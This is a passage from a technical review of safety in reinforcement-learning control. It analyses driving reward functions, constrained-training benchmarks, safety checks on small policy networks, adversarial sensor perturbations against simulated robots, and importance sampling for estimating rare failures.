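Later reviews found similar practices but did not repeat the crash-rate calculation. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises driving rewards for adding objectives into one sum and ignoring the driving context, and calls for a framework to validate these rewards. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA driving simulator, also objects that a single number hides trade-offs that real deployments must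 handle separately.

The same arithmetic applies to recent rewards. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 for reaching the goal, subtracts 0.75 for each collision and lets the run continue after a collision. A car that hits something once and still arrives scores 0.25, more than a car that never moves. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 for arrival and subtracts 50 for a collision, so on these two terms alone an attempt is worthwhile unless more than two in three attempts end in a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arrival and subtracts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, which puts the break-even collision rate at 62.5%. The last two rewards also include terms for factors such as progress and smoothness, so these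 percentages describe the rewards at the end of a run and do not predict how often the trained cars crash.

*Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) suggests a collision penalty of about 3,000. That would still be too small for the vehicle with the two routes, for which it amounts to 3 points against a gain of 10. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) deliberately make some simulated drivers reckless. To vary the traffic, they draw each driver's collision penalty coefficient at random, and they scale the penalty up with speed. A driver with a coefficient of 0.1 loses 0.2 points for a collision at 10 metres a second, less than the 0.25 it earns at each waypoint.

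Some recent work tries to improve the reward itself. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds a risk term that grows as the car gets dangerously close to other vehicles and obstacles, so the policy gets a signal before any crash. By the standard of Knox and colleagues, this term is a hint about how to drive, and it needs to be checked to ensure it doesn't change which policy is best. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's, but the measure is only as reliable as the person's stated preferences.

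*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) goes further, deriving the terms of a reward from a task description and then asking people to compare outcomes to narrow down the weights. This could catch a reward that ranks a crash above staying parked. But the result is still a weighted sum with fixed weights, so it cannot single out the right policy for the three-region patrol, and enough reward from other terms can still outweigh the penalty for a crash.

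## Simulation experiments on network size and constrained training

Analysis of a reward identifies the best policy under it, but training may produce a different one. In simulation, researchers can investigate why by changing the network or the training method while keeping the plant and the task the same. In the experiments so far, unsafe behaviour has been linked more to how the weights were trained than to a shortage of units.

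### Linear policies on locomotion tasks

By 2017, reinforcement learning had taught simulated robots to run and hop, and researchers largely credited the multilayer network. To test this belief, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, trained linear policies, each a single affine map, on six standard tasks and compared their scores with published scores for fully connected networks. The linear policies reached 86% to 99.5% of the network's score on five robots, including a humanoid, and nearly three times its score on a swimmer. Rajeswaran and colleagues then put a layer of sine units with fixed random weights in front of the linear map and trained only the output weights. These policies beat the networks on five tasks and reached 96% of the network's score on the sixth.

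The linear policies and the published networks differed in both architecture and training algorithm. But Rajeswaran and colleagues also matched the published scores with networks they trained themselves, so the difference in algorithm probably does not explain the result.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, also simplified the training. Their method randomly perturbs the weights of a linear policy and uses the resulting scores to improve them. It learned the standard locomotion tasks from about as little experience as the best methods of the time, with at least 15 times less computation than the fastest of them. This let them repeat the training with hundreds of random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. Performance varied so much between seeds that they doubted the usual comparisons based on a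 handful of runs. Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers*, later used the same search to tune the three parameters of a PID controller. In one simulation, the plant's gain drifted by 30% over 400 episodes, and the search kept the response close to its target throughout.

The linear policies did well partly because each locomotion episode started close to the desired gait and ended if the robot fell, so a policy had to work only in a narrow range of states. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that a small push made a trained walker fall and that it could not get up again. They then made the tasks harder by starting some episodes with the robot on the ground, letting episodes continue after a fall, and making some robots heavier or weaker. The linear walker learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient.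 A policy with 500 fixed sine units did best, followed by the fully connected network. Extra capacity therefore helped once the policy had to work in more of the state space, but it did not require training several layers.

### Larger networks

Bigger networks have often produced better results in supervised learning. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in reinforcement learning, it is still hard to add parameters without making performance worse. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes small MLPs as the convention in the leading algorithms that train a policy and a critic together.

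Layer normalisation and skip connections make larger MLPs easier to train. Layer normalisation rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread, and skip connections add a layer's input to its output. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds both critical for preventing large policy networks from collapsing during training. A policy that uses them is still a continuous function without memory, so the limits on such functions still apply. However, layer normalisation divides by a number that depends on the input, so a ReLU policy that uses it is no longer piecewise affine.

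Most of the benefit of size seems to come from the critic. According to *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), earlier researchers mainly enlarged the critic after finding that a larger policy network worsened performance. The same paper reports that depth improved performance on goal-reaching tasks, and that networks for a simulated humanoid began to benefit from larger training batches as they grew from 4 to 64 layers. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) reports no large improvement from enlarging only the policy network, to 106 million parameters for a humanoid. That network is a diffusion model, which produces an action by repeatedly refining random noise, so the result may not apply to a plain MLP.

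Recent practice fits this pattern. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of benchmark tasks for constrained training, uses policies with four layers of 32 units and critics with five layers of 256. For its humanoid, the policy has about 16,000 parameters and the critic about 360,000. The deployed controller doesn't run the critic, so the critic's size adds nothing to the time per control cycle.

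These findings about network size concern reward and goal-reaching. A larger network that achieves higher reward may violate limits more or less often, and the only way to find out is to count violations in an experiment.

### Small networks under a safety check

Cao and colleagues counted constraint violations while varying network size and training method. Their policies had two hidden layers of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 tanh units each. They trained every size for both a cart-pole and a quadrotor, at both 50 and 100 cycles a second. The quadrotor policy took twelve state variables as input and set the thrust of each of the four rotors. The quadrotor had to stay within 4 metres of the centre horizontally, tilt by less than 1.5 radians (86 degrees) and keep within height and speed limits.

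The experiments used two training methods, SAC with a Lagrange multiplier on the constraints and the evolution strategy. Each method trained some networks to control the plant alone and others to add a correction to a fixed linear controller. A policy passed the safety check if simulation gave 99% confidence that it would break a limit in at most 1% of runs. About 460 consecutive runs without a violation are enough to meet this standard.

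| Plant and rate | SAC-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian + linear | Evolution strategy | Evolution strategy + linear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cart-pole, 50 Hz | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Cart-pole, 100 Hz | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Quadrotor, 50 Hz | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Quadrotor, 100 Hz | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

On the cart-pole, the evolution strategy found weights that pass for every network size, even two units per layer, so SAC's failures there are failures of training. Size mattered on the quadrotor, where the evolution strategy alone failed with 2 and 4 units per layer at 50 Hz and with 2 at 100 Hz. After a policy passed, Cao and colleagues enlarged the region of starting states and retrained the policy, repeating this for as long as it kept passing. The larger quadrotor networks tended to end with smaller regions, which they attribute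 to the evolution strategy's difficulty in estimating a good direction when there are many weights.

SAC's most worrying results are with the linear controller. Cao and colleagues had certified this controller on an approximate model of the plant, and a correction of zero would have left it unchanged. SAC's correction still failed the check in five of ten cases on the cart-pole and in all ten on the quadrotor. Training probably made a safe controller unsafe in many of these cases.

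The check on SAC's policies was also easier, because they had to be safe only from the initial region of starting states and under nominal conditions, while the evolution strategy's policies also had to achieve a promised return.

In an earlier study, *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) measured how often converged policies fail. On the cart-pole, plain SAC broke a limit in 13.7% of runs and SAC with a multiplier in 2.6%. On the quadrotor, in a simulator adapted from the suite by Yuan and colleagues, plain SAC broke a limit in 8.6% of runs and SAC with a multiplier in 47.6%. SAC with a multiplier may have done worse on the quadrotor because the multiplier was still oscillating when training stopped, as in the three-region patrol, but that is a guess.

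The learning curves did not show this. All the SAC variants had converged to similar average returns, yet the worst cart-pole run with the multiplier scored 10, compared with a worst score of 453 for the evolution strategy.

### The same policies on hardware

Cao and colleagues then ran the best passing policy of each kind on a real cart-pole and a real quadrotor, without further training. They started the cart 0.28 metres from its target, the farthest the rail allowed. The plain evolution-strategy policy stabilised the pole at both control rates. The one plain SAC policy that had passed, at 100 Hz, was severely unstable. With the linear controller added, the SAC policies oscillated at both rates, and the evolution-strategy policies oscillated slightly at 50 Hz and persistently at 100 Hz.

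On the quadrotor, the plain evolution-strategy policy flew a course of waypoints in an indoor cage. The version with the linear controller crashed at both rates, although it was the only design that had passed the simulated check at every size. It had also outperformed the plain policy in a detailed simulation supplied by the quadrotor's manufacturer.

Cao and colleagues blame the linear controller, which they derived from an approximate model that did not match the real quadrotor well. Experiments by Curcio and colleagues support this explanation. Their linear controller, flying the quadrotor by itself, failed when a powerful fan blew on it, while their evolution-strategy policies finished the course. They also tested policies from the first stage of training that had passed the check only for a small region of starting states. One of these, trained without noise, could not stabilise the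 real cart-pole, but its final-stage successor could.

The statistical guarantee covers only starting states and disturbances drawn from the simulated distribution, so the crashes do not contradict it. On this evidence, a high pass rate in simulation is a poor basis for choosing between controller designs when one relies more on an accurate model.

### What the comparison leaves open

The largest networks in the study by Cao and colleagues had 32 units per layer, far fewer than the 256 common with SAC, so the table shows how SAC performs in conditions that do not suit it. Curcio and colleagues report SAC failure rates from only one policy per method, so those rates do not show how larger networks would change the result.

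The evolution strategy also used far more computing time than SAC. It ran on up to 1,000 processor cores, for one to four hours on the cart-pole and sometimes for more than ten hours on the quadrotor. SAC trained for a million steps, which took about three hours on a single, faster core. If all 1,000 cores were running, the evolution strategy used several hundred times as many core-hours as SAC on the cart-pole. More steps might have helped SAC, although its average return had already levelled off in the earlier study.

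The two methods also learn from different runs. The evolution strategy concentrates on the worst runs in its training set. When the safety check finds a failure, training resumes with that run's starting state and disturbances added to the set. SAC's failures were never added to its training this way. The experiment therefore compares whole training procedures, and a version of SAC that trained on its own failures could do better than the one in the table. Each count also covers five network sizes with only one run per size, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the results depended on the random seed.

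### Benchmarks with a cost budget

Most work on constrained training uses shared benchmarks in which the simulator reports a cost alongside the reward. OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019, with robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Safety-Gymnasium followed in 2023 and added speed limits for walking robots. Yuan and colleagues' safe-control-gym is closer to control engineering, with cart-poles and quadrotors. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that Safety-Gymnasium is designed around budgets for expected total cost, usually 25 per episode.

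Tomilin and colleagues rebuilt several Safety-Gymnasium tasks to run on graphics processors and added new ones. They trained each policy for 500 million steps, compared with one million for SAC in the study by Cao and colleagues, and repeated every experiment with ten seeds. A method counts as safe on a task if its final policies have an average cost below 25 per episode. The table gives the share of eight tasks on which each method was safe at each of three difficulty levels. The last column gives the number of the 24 combinations of task and level in which the method earned the highest reward among the safe methods.

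| Method | Treatment of cost | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | Ignores it | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward at a fixed weight | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Learns a Lagrange multiplier | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| PPOPID | Sets the multiplier with a PID rule | 100% | 50% | 88% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 38% | 25% | 12% | 1 |
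| P3O | Raises a penalty while over budget | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Limits each policy update and its expected cost | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 75% | 62% | 38% | 3 |

The row for PPOCost shows the problem with using a fixed penalty weight for violations. In a task where a small robot drives between goals, the same weight produced a cost of 10 at the first level, 50 at the second and 88 at the third, as the number of hazards increased. The learned multiplier in PPOLag adjusted to the task and kept the cost below 25 at all three levels.

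The percentages don't show how close some results were to the limit. PPOLag's only failure had a cost of 25.3, and three of FOCOPS's four failures had costs between 25.1 and 26.6. PPOSauté, however, often exceeded the limit by a factor of three or more.

A method can also count as safe because its robot does almost nothing. At the hardest level of a task in which a six-legged robot must walk while keeping four legs off the ground, PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO all had costs below 2 and rewards of at most 0.1. Unconstrained PPO had a reward of 15.6 and a cost of 136. On two of the easiest tasks, even PPO stayed within the cost limit, so those tasks cannot distinguish constrained methods from unconstrained ones.

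Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. In a task where the robot pushes a block, tightening PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81. Before the change, FOCOPS, which does not use clipping, had the highest reward at 50. Costs stayed close to 25 throughout, so the setting affected constraint satisfaction much less than reward.

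### Random seeds and violations during training

Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the easiest level to find out how many seeds are enough. The 95% confidence interval for a method's final score was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On the hardest tasks it was still about ±30% with 20 seeds, because some training runs never produced a useful policy. Three seeds can also understate the uncertainty. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to score similarly.

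Many papers still use three seeds. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) trained FOCOPS, P3O and CUP on a driving task with a cost budget of 25. All three methods met the budget at the easiest level. At the next level every run exceeded it, with average costs from 45 to 133, too far over the budget for the choice of seeds to explain. At the third level, the averages were 28, 33 and 59, but one of each method's three seeds stayed within the budget. A researcher who ran only that seed would have reported a safe policy. None of the policies completed a stage of the route, so the low costs were not much of an achievement.

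Final costs also don't show whether a method exceeded the budget during training. On a humanoid task with a speed limit, PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O all exceeded the budget during training but finished within it. P3O exceeded it by more than 25 on average over all of training, so its typical cost was over twice the limit. PPOPID exceeded the budget by less than PPOLag wherever either exceeded it, as its designers intended. On the block-pushing task and one other navigation task, all four methods whose training Tomilin and colleagues analysed noticeably exceeded the budget.

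### Why an average within budget is not a hard constraint

A cost budget permits individual violations. If each step beyond a limit costs 1 and the total cost $C$ of a run averages at most $d$, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(C\ge a)\ \le\ \frac{d}{a}.$$

An average budget of $d=25$ allows up to a quarter of the runs to contain 100 or more violated steps. To ensure from the average alone that at most 1% of runs contain any violation, the budget would have to be 0.01, 2,500 times smaller than the usual limit. The strictest budget that Tomilin and colleagues tried was 15. PPOLag met it, but lost more reward when they tightened the budget from 25 to 15 than it gained when they loosened it from 25 to 35.

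The two requirements differ, which helps explain why some results seem to conflict. SAC with a multiplier met the cost budget on all four tasks on which Tomilin and colleagues tested it, whereas a similar method, without the linear controller, passed the check by Cao and colleagues in only 1 of 20 cases. The studies also used different tasks, network sizes and amounts of training. In the goal task of Tomilin and colleagues, SAC with a multiplier had an average cost of 5.4, well within the budget of 25. A policy with that average could still touch a hazard in every episode, in which case it would fail the check by Cao and colleagues.

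Average cost can even rank methods in the wrong order. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts how often individual episodes exceed their cost budget. Its policies adapt to a new task by reading a record of their own experience, unlike memoryless MLPs, but the same count can be made for any policy. On a simulated running robot, A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD but went over budget more often. On a four-legged robot, A-Lag went over budget in 18% of episodes and Safe AD in 36%, yet the excess cost averaged about 2.2 per episode for both because A-Lag's violations were twice as large.

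## Searches for rare failures in trained controllers

Counting violations in random runs works well for policies that fail often. Rare failures take far more runs to detect, so an engineer may do better to search for them deliberately.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a policy fails with probability at least $\varepsilon$ in each independent run. The chance of seeing no failure in $N$ runs is then at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. To exclude such a policy with confidence $1-\delta$, an engineer has to push this chance below $\delta$, which requires

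$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}\ \approx\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Ruling out a failure probability of 1% or higher with 99% confidence takes 459 runs without a failure. Ruling out a probability of one in a billion or higher with the same confidence takes about 4.6 billion such runs, or almost 8,800 years of operation if each run lasts a minute.

The formula assumes that the policy takes the test once. A policy that fails in exactly 1% of runs has a 1% chance of passing the 459-run test, so an engineer who keeps retraining and retesting will eventually get a pass by chance. With 70 such policies, the odds are about even that at least one passes. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of attempts corrects for this. For 70 attempts, it raises the number of runs per test only to 881.

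A change in operating conditions is harder to handle, because the failure probability depends on the conditions as well as on the policy. Suppose a drone crashes whenever a gust exceeds a certain strength, and the simulator produces such a gust in one run in 10,000. The drone will probably pass the 459-run test, and the pass is correct because its failure probability in the simulator is below 1%. At a windy site where one run in 20 has such a gust, the same drone crashes in 5% of runs. If no condition is more than $M$ times as likely at the new site as in the test, the failure probability there is at most $M\varepsilon$. Here $M$ is 500, so a tested limit of 1% becomes a limit of 500%, which rules out no failure probability. $M$ is infinite for an effect that the simulator omits.

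### Errors chosen to make the controller fail

Instead of waiting for a failure, an engineer can let an optimiser look for one. In the usual set-up, the optimiser adds a small error $e_t$ to the measured state at every step, and the policy computes its command from the false reading:

$$u_t=\pi(s_t+e_t),\qquad |e_{t,i}|\le b\ \text{ for every measurement } i.$$

The bound $b$ keeps each error small. In another version, the optimiser adds the error to the command instead. Researchers call the optimiser an adversary or attacker, even when the errors represent sensor faults rather than a deliberate attack.

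The simplest attackers use the network's gradient. Anyone who has the weights can compute how the output changes with each measurement, then shift every measurement by $b$ in the direction that changes the output most. Repeating this in smaller steps usually finds a larger change. However, the largest change in the current command isn't always the most harmful over a whole run. A stronger attacker is a second network trained by reinforcement learning to choose which errors to add. The controller's weights stay fixed, so the attacker can treat the controller as part of the plant. The attacker's problem is then an ordinary MDP with the sign of the reward reversed, and the same PPO algorithm that trained the controller can solve it.

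A steep policy makes the attacker's job easier. Its Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how far the command can change per unit of input, and for a ReLU network it is the slope of the steepest affine piece. Suppose the measured angle of the pole can be wrong by 0.02 radians, about one degree, and the motor can push with up to 10 newtons in either direction:

- With $L=20$ newtons per radian, the error changes the command by at most 0.4 newtons.
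- With $L=1{,}000$, it can change the command by 20 newtons, from a full push left to a full push right.

The attacker also benefits from having many inputs to change. Suppose a command depends on 34 measurements, with a slope of 1 in each. Errors of size $b$ that all push the command the same way change it by $34b$. Independent random errors, spread evenly between $-b$ and $b$, mostly cancel, and the typical change is $\sqrt{34/3}\,b\approx3.4b$. The chosen errors thus change the command about ten times as much in a single step. They can also keep pushing in the same direction at the next step, while random errors are drawn again.

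### Attacks on simulated walking robots

Experiments on simulated walking robots show how large the difference can be over a whole run. Zhang, Duan and colleagues attacked policies for two four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Each policy was an MLP with two hidden layers of 128 units. It was trained with PPO and received 34 state variables 100 times a second. The learned attacker set the amount of error added to each variable. Every number in the table comes from 20 runs of up to four seconds.

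| Robot and error bound | Errors | Forward speed (m/s) | Falls per 1,000 control steps |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Aliengo, 0.025 | None | 3.78 | 4.6 |
| | Random | 3.75 | 4.9 |
| | Learned attacker | 3.27 | 14.2 |
| ANYmal, 0.1 | None | 3.97 | 0.25 |
| | Random | 3.96 | 0.29 |
| | Learned attacker | 3.05 | 7.5 |

Random errors slowed both robots by less than 1%. The attacker, with the same error bound, slowed Aliengo by 13% and ANYmal by 23%. (The paper gives 24% for ANYmal because it divides the loss by Aliengo's speed.) The attack increased ANYmal's falls from one in 40 seconds of walking to one in 1.3 seconds. Aliengo's fall rate is less informative because, by this measure, it already fell about every two seconds without an attack.

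Even a simple attack, with a single gradient step per reading, raised ANYmal's fall rate to 3.3 per 1,000 steps, 13 times the normal rate. The learned attacker did more damage by concentrating on the body's orientation and the front legs.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, tested ANYmal on flat ground, hills and an obstacle field, with an error bound of 0.125 and ten runs on each. It never fell in the 30 runs without errors and fell once in 30 with random errors. With a learned attacker it fell ten times, and its average speed dropped from around 3.6 metres a second to between 2.2 and 2.4. Ten runs per terrain are enough to show that random errors are a poor substitute for a search, but too few to rank the attacks. Two of the gradient-based attacks caused as many falls on flat ground as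 the learned attacker did.

In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker against a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The attacker could alter the sensor readings, the commands and the strength of the motors, but only within the ranges used for domain randomisation. Training penalised it for every time step on which it intervened. A policy trained with domain randomisation succeeded in 94.4% of runs when the simulator drew the disturbances at random, and in none when the attacker chose them. In one run, the attacker did nothing while the robot was on flat ground, then intervened for a few time steps as the robot was about to climb a staircase, which made it fall.

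Domain randomisation did not make this policy safe across the ranges it had trained on, because the method optimises an average that rare harmful sequences barely affect.

### Defences and what they cost

The obvious defence is adversarial training, which continues training the policy while an attacker interferes. Zhang, Cao and colleagues alternated between improving the attacker and improving the humanoid's policy. The resulting policy succeeded in 95.7% of runs under attack and 97.4% under random disturbances. Without disturbances, it also tracked its commanded speed slightly better than the domain-randomised policy.

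How much performance the policy loses in undisturbed conditions depends on how the attacker behaves during training. When Zhang, Cao and colleagues let the attacker interfere at every step, the policy became overcautious and performed worse without disturbances than the domain-randomised policy. Limiting the attacker to critical moments avoided most of this loss, but limiting it too severely left the policy with too little training against attacks.

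*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much normal return is lost when a policy is trained to withstand errors in its commands. It compared ordinary training with TD3, an algorithm that uses two critics like SAC, to a 2019 method that trains a policy alongside an attacker. On a simulated cheetah, the 2019 method cut the return without attacks from 9,745 to 1,461. It also gave no protection, scoring 676 under the strongest attack, compared with 2,941 for the undefended policy. On a two-legged walker, it reduced the normal return by 34% but raised the return under the strongest attack from 740 to 1,070.

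Nie and colleagues' own method trains an extra critic instead of a separate attacker. The critic predicts the return if every future command contains the worst permitted error, and the method improves the policy on a blend of this prediction and the normal one. On all four robots in the comparison, the policy achieved a higher return than ordinary TD3 even without attacks. But the protection was modest. The cheetah's return fell from 12,088 without attacks to 3,228 under the strongest attack, hardly better than the undefended policy's.

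Another defence is a smoothness penalty, which lowers the score of a policy whose output changes too much when its input moves within the error bound. This needs no extra runs under attack. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, analyse three methods that add a robustness term to the training objective. SA-Reg uses the smoothness penalty. Radial trains on the worst action probabilities that the permitted errors can cause, and WocaR-RL favours actions whose outcome would still be good under attack. Andam and colleagues derive bounds on the loss from an attack that contain the terms of all three. The simplest is

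$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\ \le\ \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[D(s)\big],$$

where $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$ is the policy under the worst attack, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward per step in absolute value, and $D(s)$ the distance, from 0 to 1, between the action probabilities with and without the attack. The bounds for Radial and WocaR-RL contain the same distance as an additional term, which helps to explain why adding a smoothness penalty improves both methods.

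The bound is a very weak guarantee. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, it multiplies the average distance by 20,000, although no return can exceed 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 points, the average distance would have to be below 0.0005. The bound is more useful as a guide to what training should reduce.

Andam and colleagues also replace the fixed weight on the robustness term with a learned Lagrange multiplier, and the designer chooses the largest acceptable loss under attack. They call this family of methods RaC. The table shows average returns for policies with two hidden layers of 64 units, first without attack and then under the most damaging of three families of attackers.

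| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RaC-SA (learned weight) | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| Radial + SA-Reg | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial (learned weight) | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
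| WocaR-RL + SA-Reg | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |

Adding the smoothness penalty to WocaR-RL lowered the walker's normal return by 25% and raised its return under attack from 185 to 4,444. Adding it to Radial increased normal return on two of the three robots, so the effect of robustness training on normal return varies. The comparison does not include a policy trained without any defence, so it does not show the full loss in normal return. On the hopper, every method's return fell by at least 43% under attack.

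The learned weight did not enforce the chosen limit. RaC-Radial had a tolerance of 20% on the cheetah, but its performance fell by 37% under the attack. The algorithm estimates the loss from sampled states and leaves out some terms of the bound, so it can accept a policy that exceeds the limit.

These averages also hide the failures that matter most for safety, because Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which discards the worst and best quarters of the runs. A walker that falls in a fifth of its runs could have the same score as one that never falls. For each method, they also report the policy that did best under attack, so a typical training run may produce a worse one.

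Their search was nevertheless unusually thorough. They trained 2,328 attackers for each method on each robot, which took about 1,382 processor-hours, while training a policy took two to three hours. Another RaC policy for the walker earned a return of 3,108 against the best attacker of one family and 1,603 against the best of another. Using only the first family would have overestimated the policy's worst-case return by almost a factor of two. Any search can miss a stronger attack, so it gives only an upper limit on worst-case performance. A lower limit requires a proof that covers all states.

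A designer can also directly limit how sharply the network's output changes with its input. If each of three layers amplifies a change in its input by at most a factor of 2, and the activations do not amplify it, the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 8. Zhang, Cao and colleagues mention such networks as an established way to smooth a robot's movements, but do not compare them with adversarial training.

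How much a Lipschitz cap limits a controller depends partly on the plant. In the plant $\dot x=3x+u$, the state moves away from zero unless the controller corrects it. With $u=-kx$ this becomes $\dot x=(3-k)x$, which is stable only if $k$ exceeds 3, so a network with a Lipschitz constant capped at 2 cannot stabilise it, however well it is trained. A low cap can also enlarge the thin set of starting positions from which a continuous policy hits an obstacle, as it would for the car in the middle of the road. The cap also does not prevent errors that enter the command after it leaves the network.

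### Whether a worst-case attacker is realistic

Ordinary sensor noise is very unlikely to reproduce an attack. The chance that 34 independent random errors all have the signs an attacker would choose is one in 17 billion at each step. The attacks on the quadrupeds also require the network's weights, and they apply the same numerical limit to errors in metres, radians and radians per second, which matches no real set of sensors. An engineer could reasonably conclude that ANYmal's falls under attack are weak evidence of how it would behave in a warehouse.

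But independent random noise isn't realistic either. A gyroscope with a calibration error is wrong in the same direction at every step. A slipping foot can corrupt several estimates at once, just when the robot is least stable. These errors don't average out, and they can be closer to an attacker's choices than to random noise.

Tests on the humanoid provide some direct evidence that training against disturbances chosen by an attacker also helps with natural ones. Zhang, Cao and colleagues tried two of their policies on the real robot, with no attacker, on slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass. In 20 attempts on each surface, the domain-randomised policy succeeded 64% of the time overall and the adversarially trained one 90%. This is one robot in one laboratory, and the adversarial training started from an already trained policy, so some of the improvement may come from additional training.

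The objection does not apply to a hard constraint, which must hold for every error within the stated bound. If the requirement instead limits the probability of failure, the engineer also needs to know how often the failures an attacker finds would occur in normal operation.

### Estimating how often rare failures occur

A search can answer that question if it tracks how probable each tested condition is. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues developed an early method of this kind for trained policies in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). One of their examples was a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in every 110,000 episodes, so an evaluation of 100,000 episodes could easily have recorded no falls.

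They trained a second network to predict the probability of failure from the starting pose. The finished policy failed too rarely to provide examples, so they trained the predictor on episodes from earlier versions of the policy, which fell much more often. To find a failure, they drew many starting poses, ran the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. For the humanoid, the median search took 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing and about 10,000 for retrying the starts that had led to falls during training. For a simulated racing car, it took 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

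To estimate the failure probability, they used importance sampling, which tests risky conditions more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose 1% of starting poses are difficult, the policy falls from 1% of those, and it never falls from the others. The overall rate is one in 10,000. If an engineer tests only difficult poses, one run in 100 ends in a fall, and each fall counts as 0.01 of a fall because difficult poses make up 1% of normal operation. In general, with $p(x)$ the normal probability of a start and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimate is

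$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,C_t,$$

where $C_t$ is 1 if run $t$ fails and 0 otherwise. Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, with $f(x)$ the true probability of failure from that start.

The estimate is correct on average as long as every start from which the policy can fail has some chance of being selected. But if the finished policy has a weakness that earlier versions did not have, the predictor may rate the starts that expose it as safe, and the test will seldom try them. Most estimates will then be far too low, and the data will contain no sign of the error. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on earlier versions failing in related ways.

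Newer methods search for failures without relying on earlier versions of the policy. Adaptive stress testing trains an attacker to cause failures through disturbances that are as probable as possible, which partly answers the objection about realism. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model to produce varied disturbances that lead to failure. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies both to a commercial self-driving lorry system and reports rare failures where random simulation had found none. It then looks for patterns of sensor noise shared by the failures, which gives engineers something to repair.

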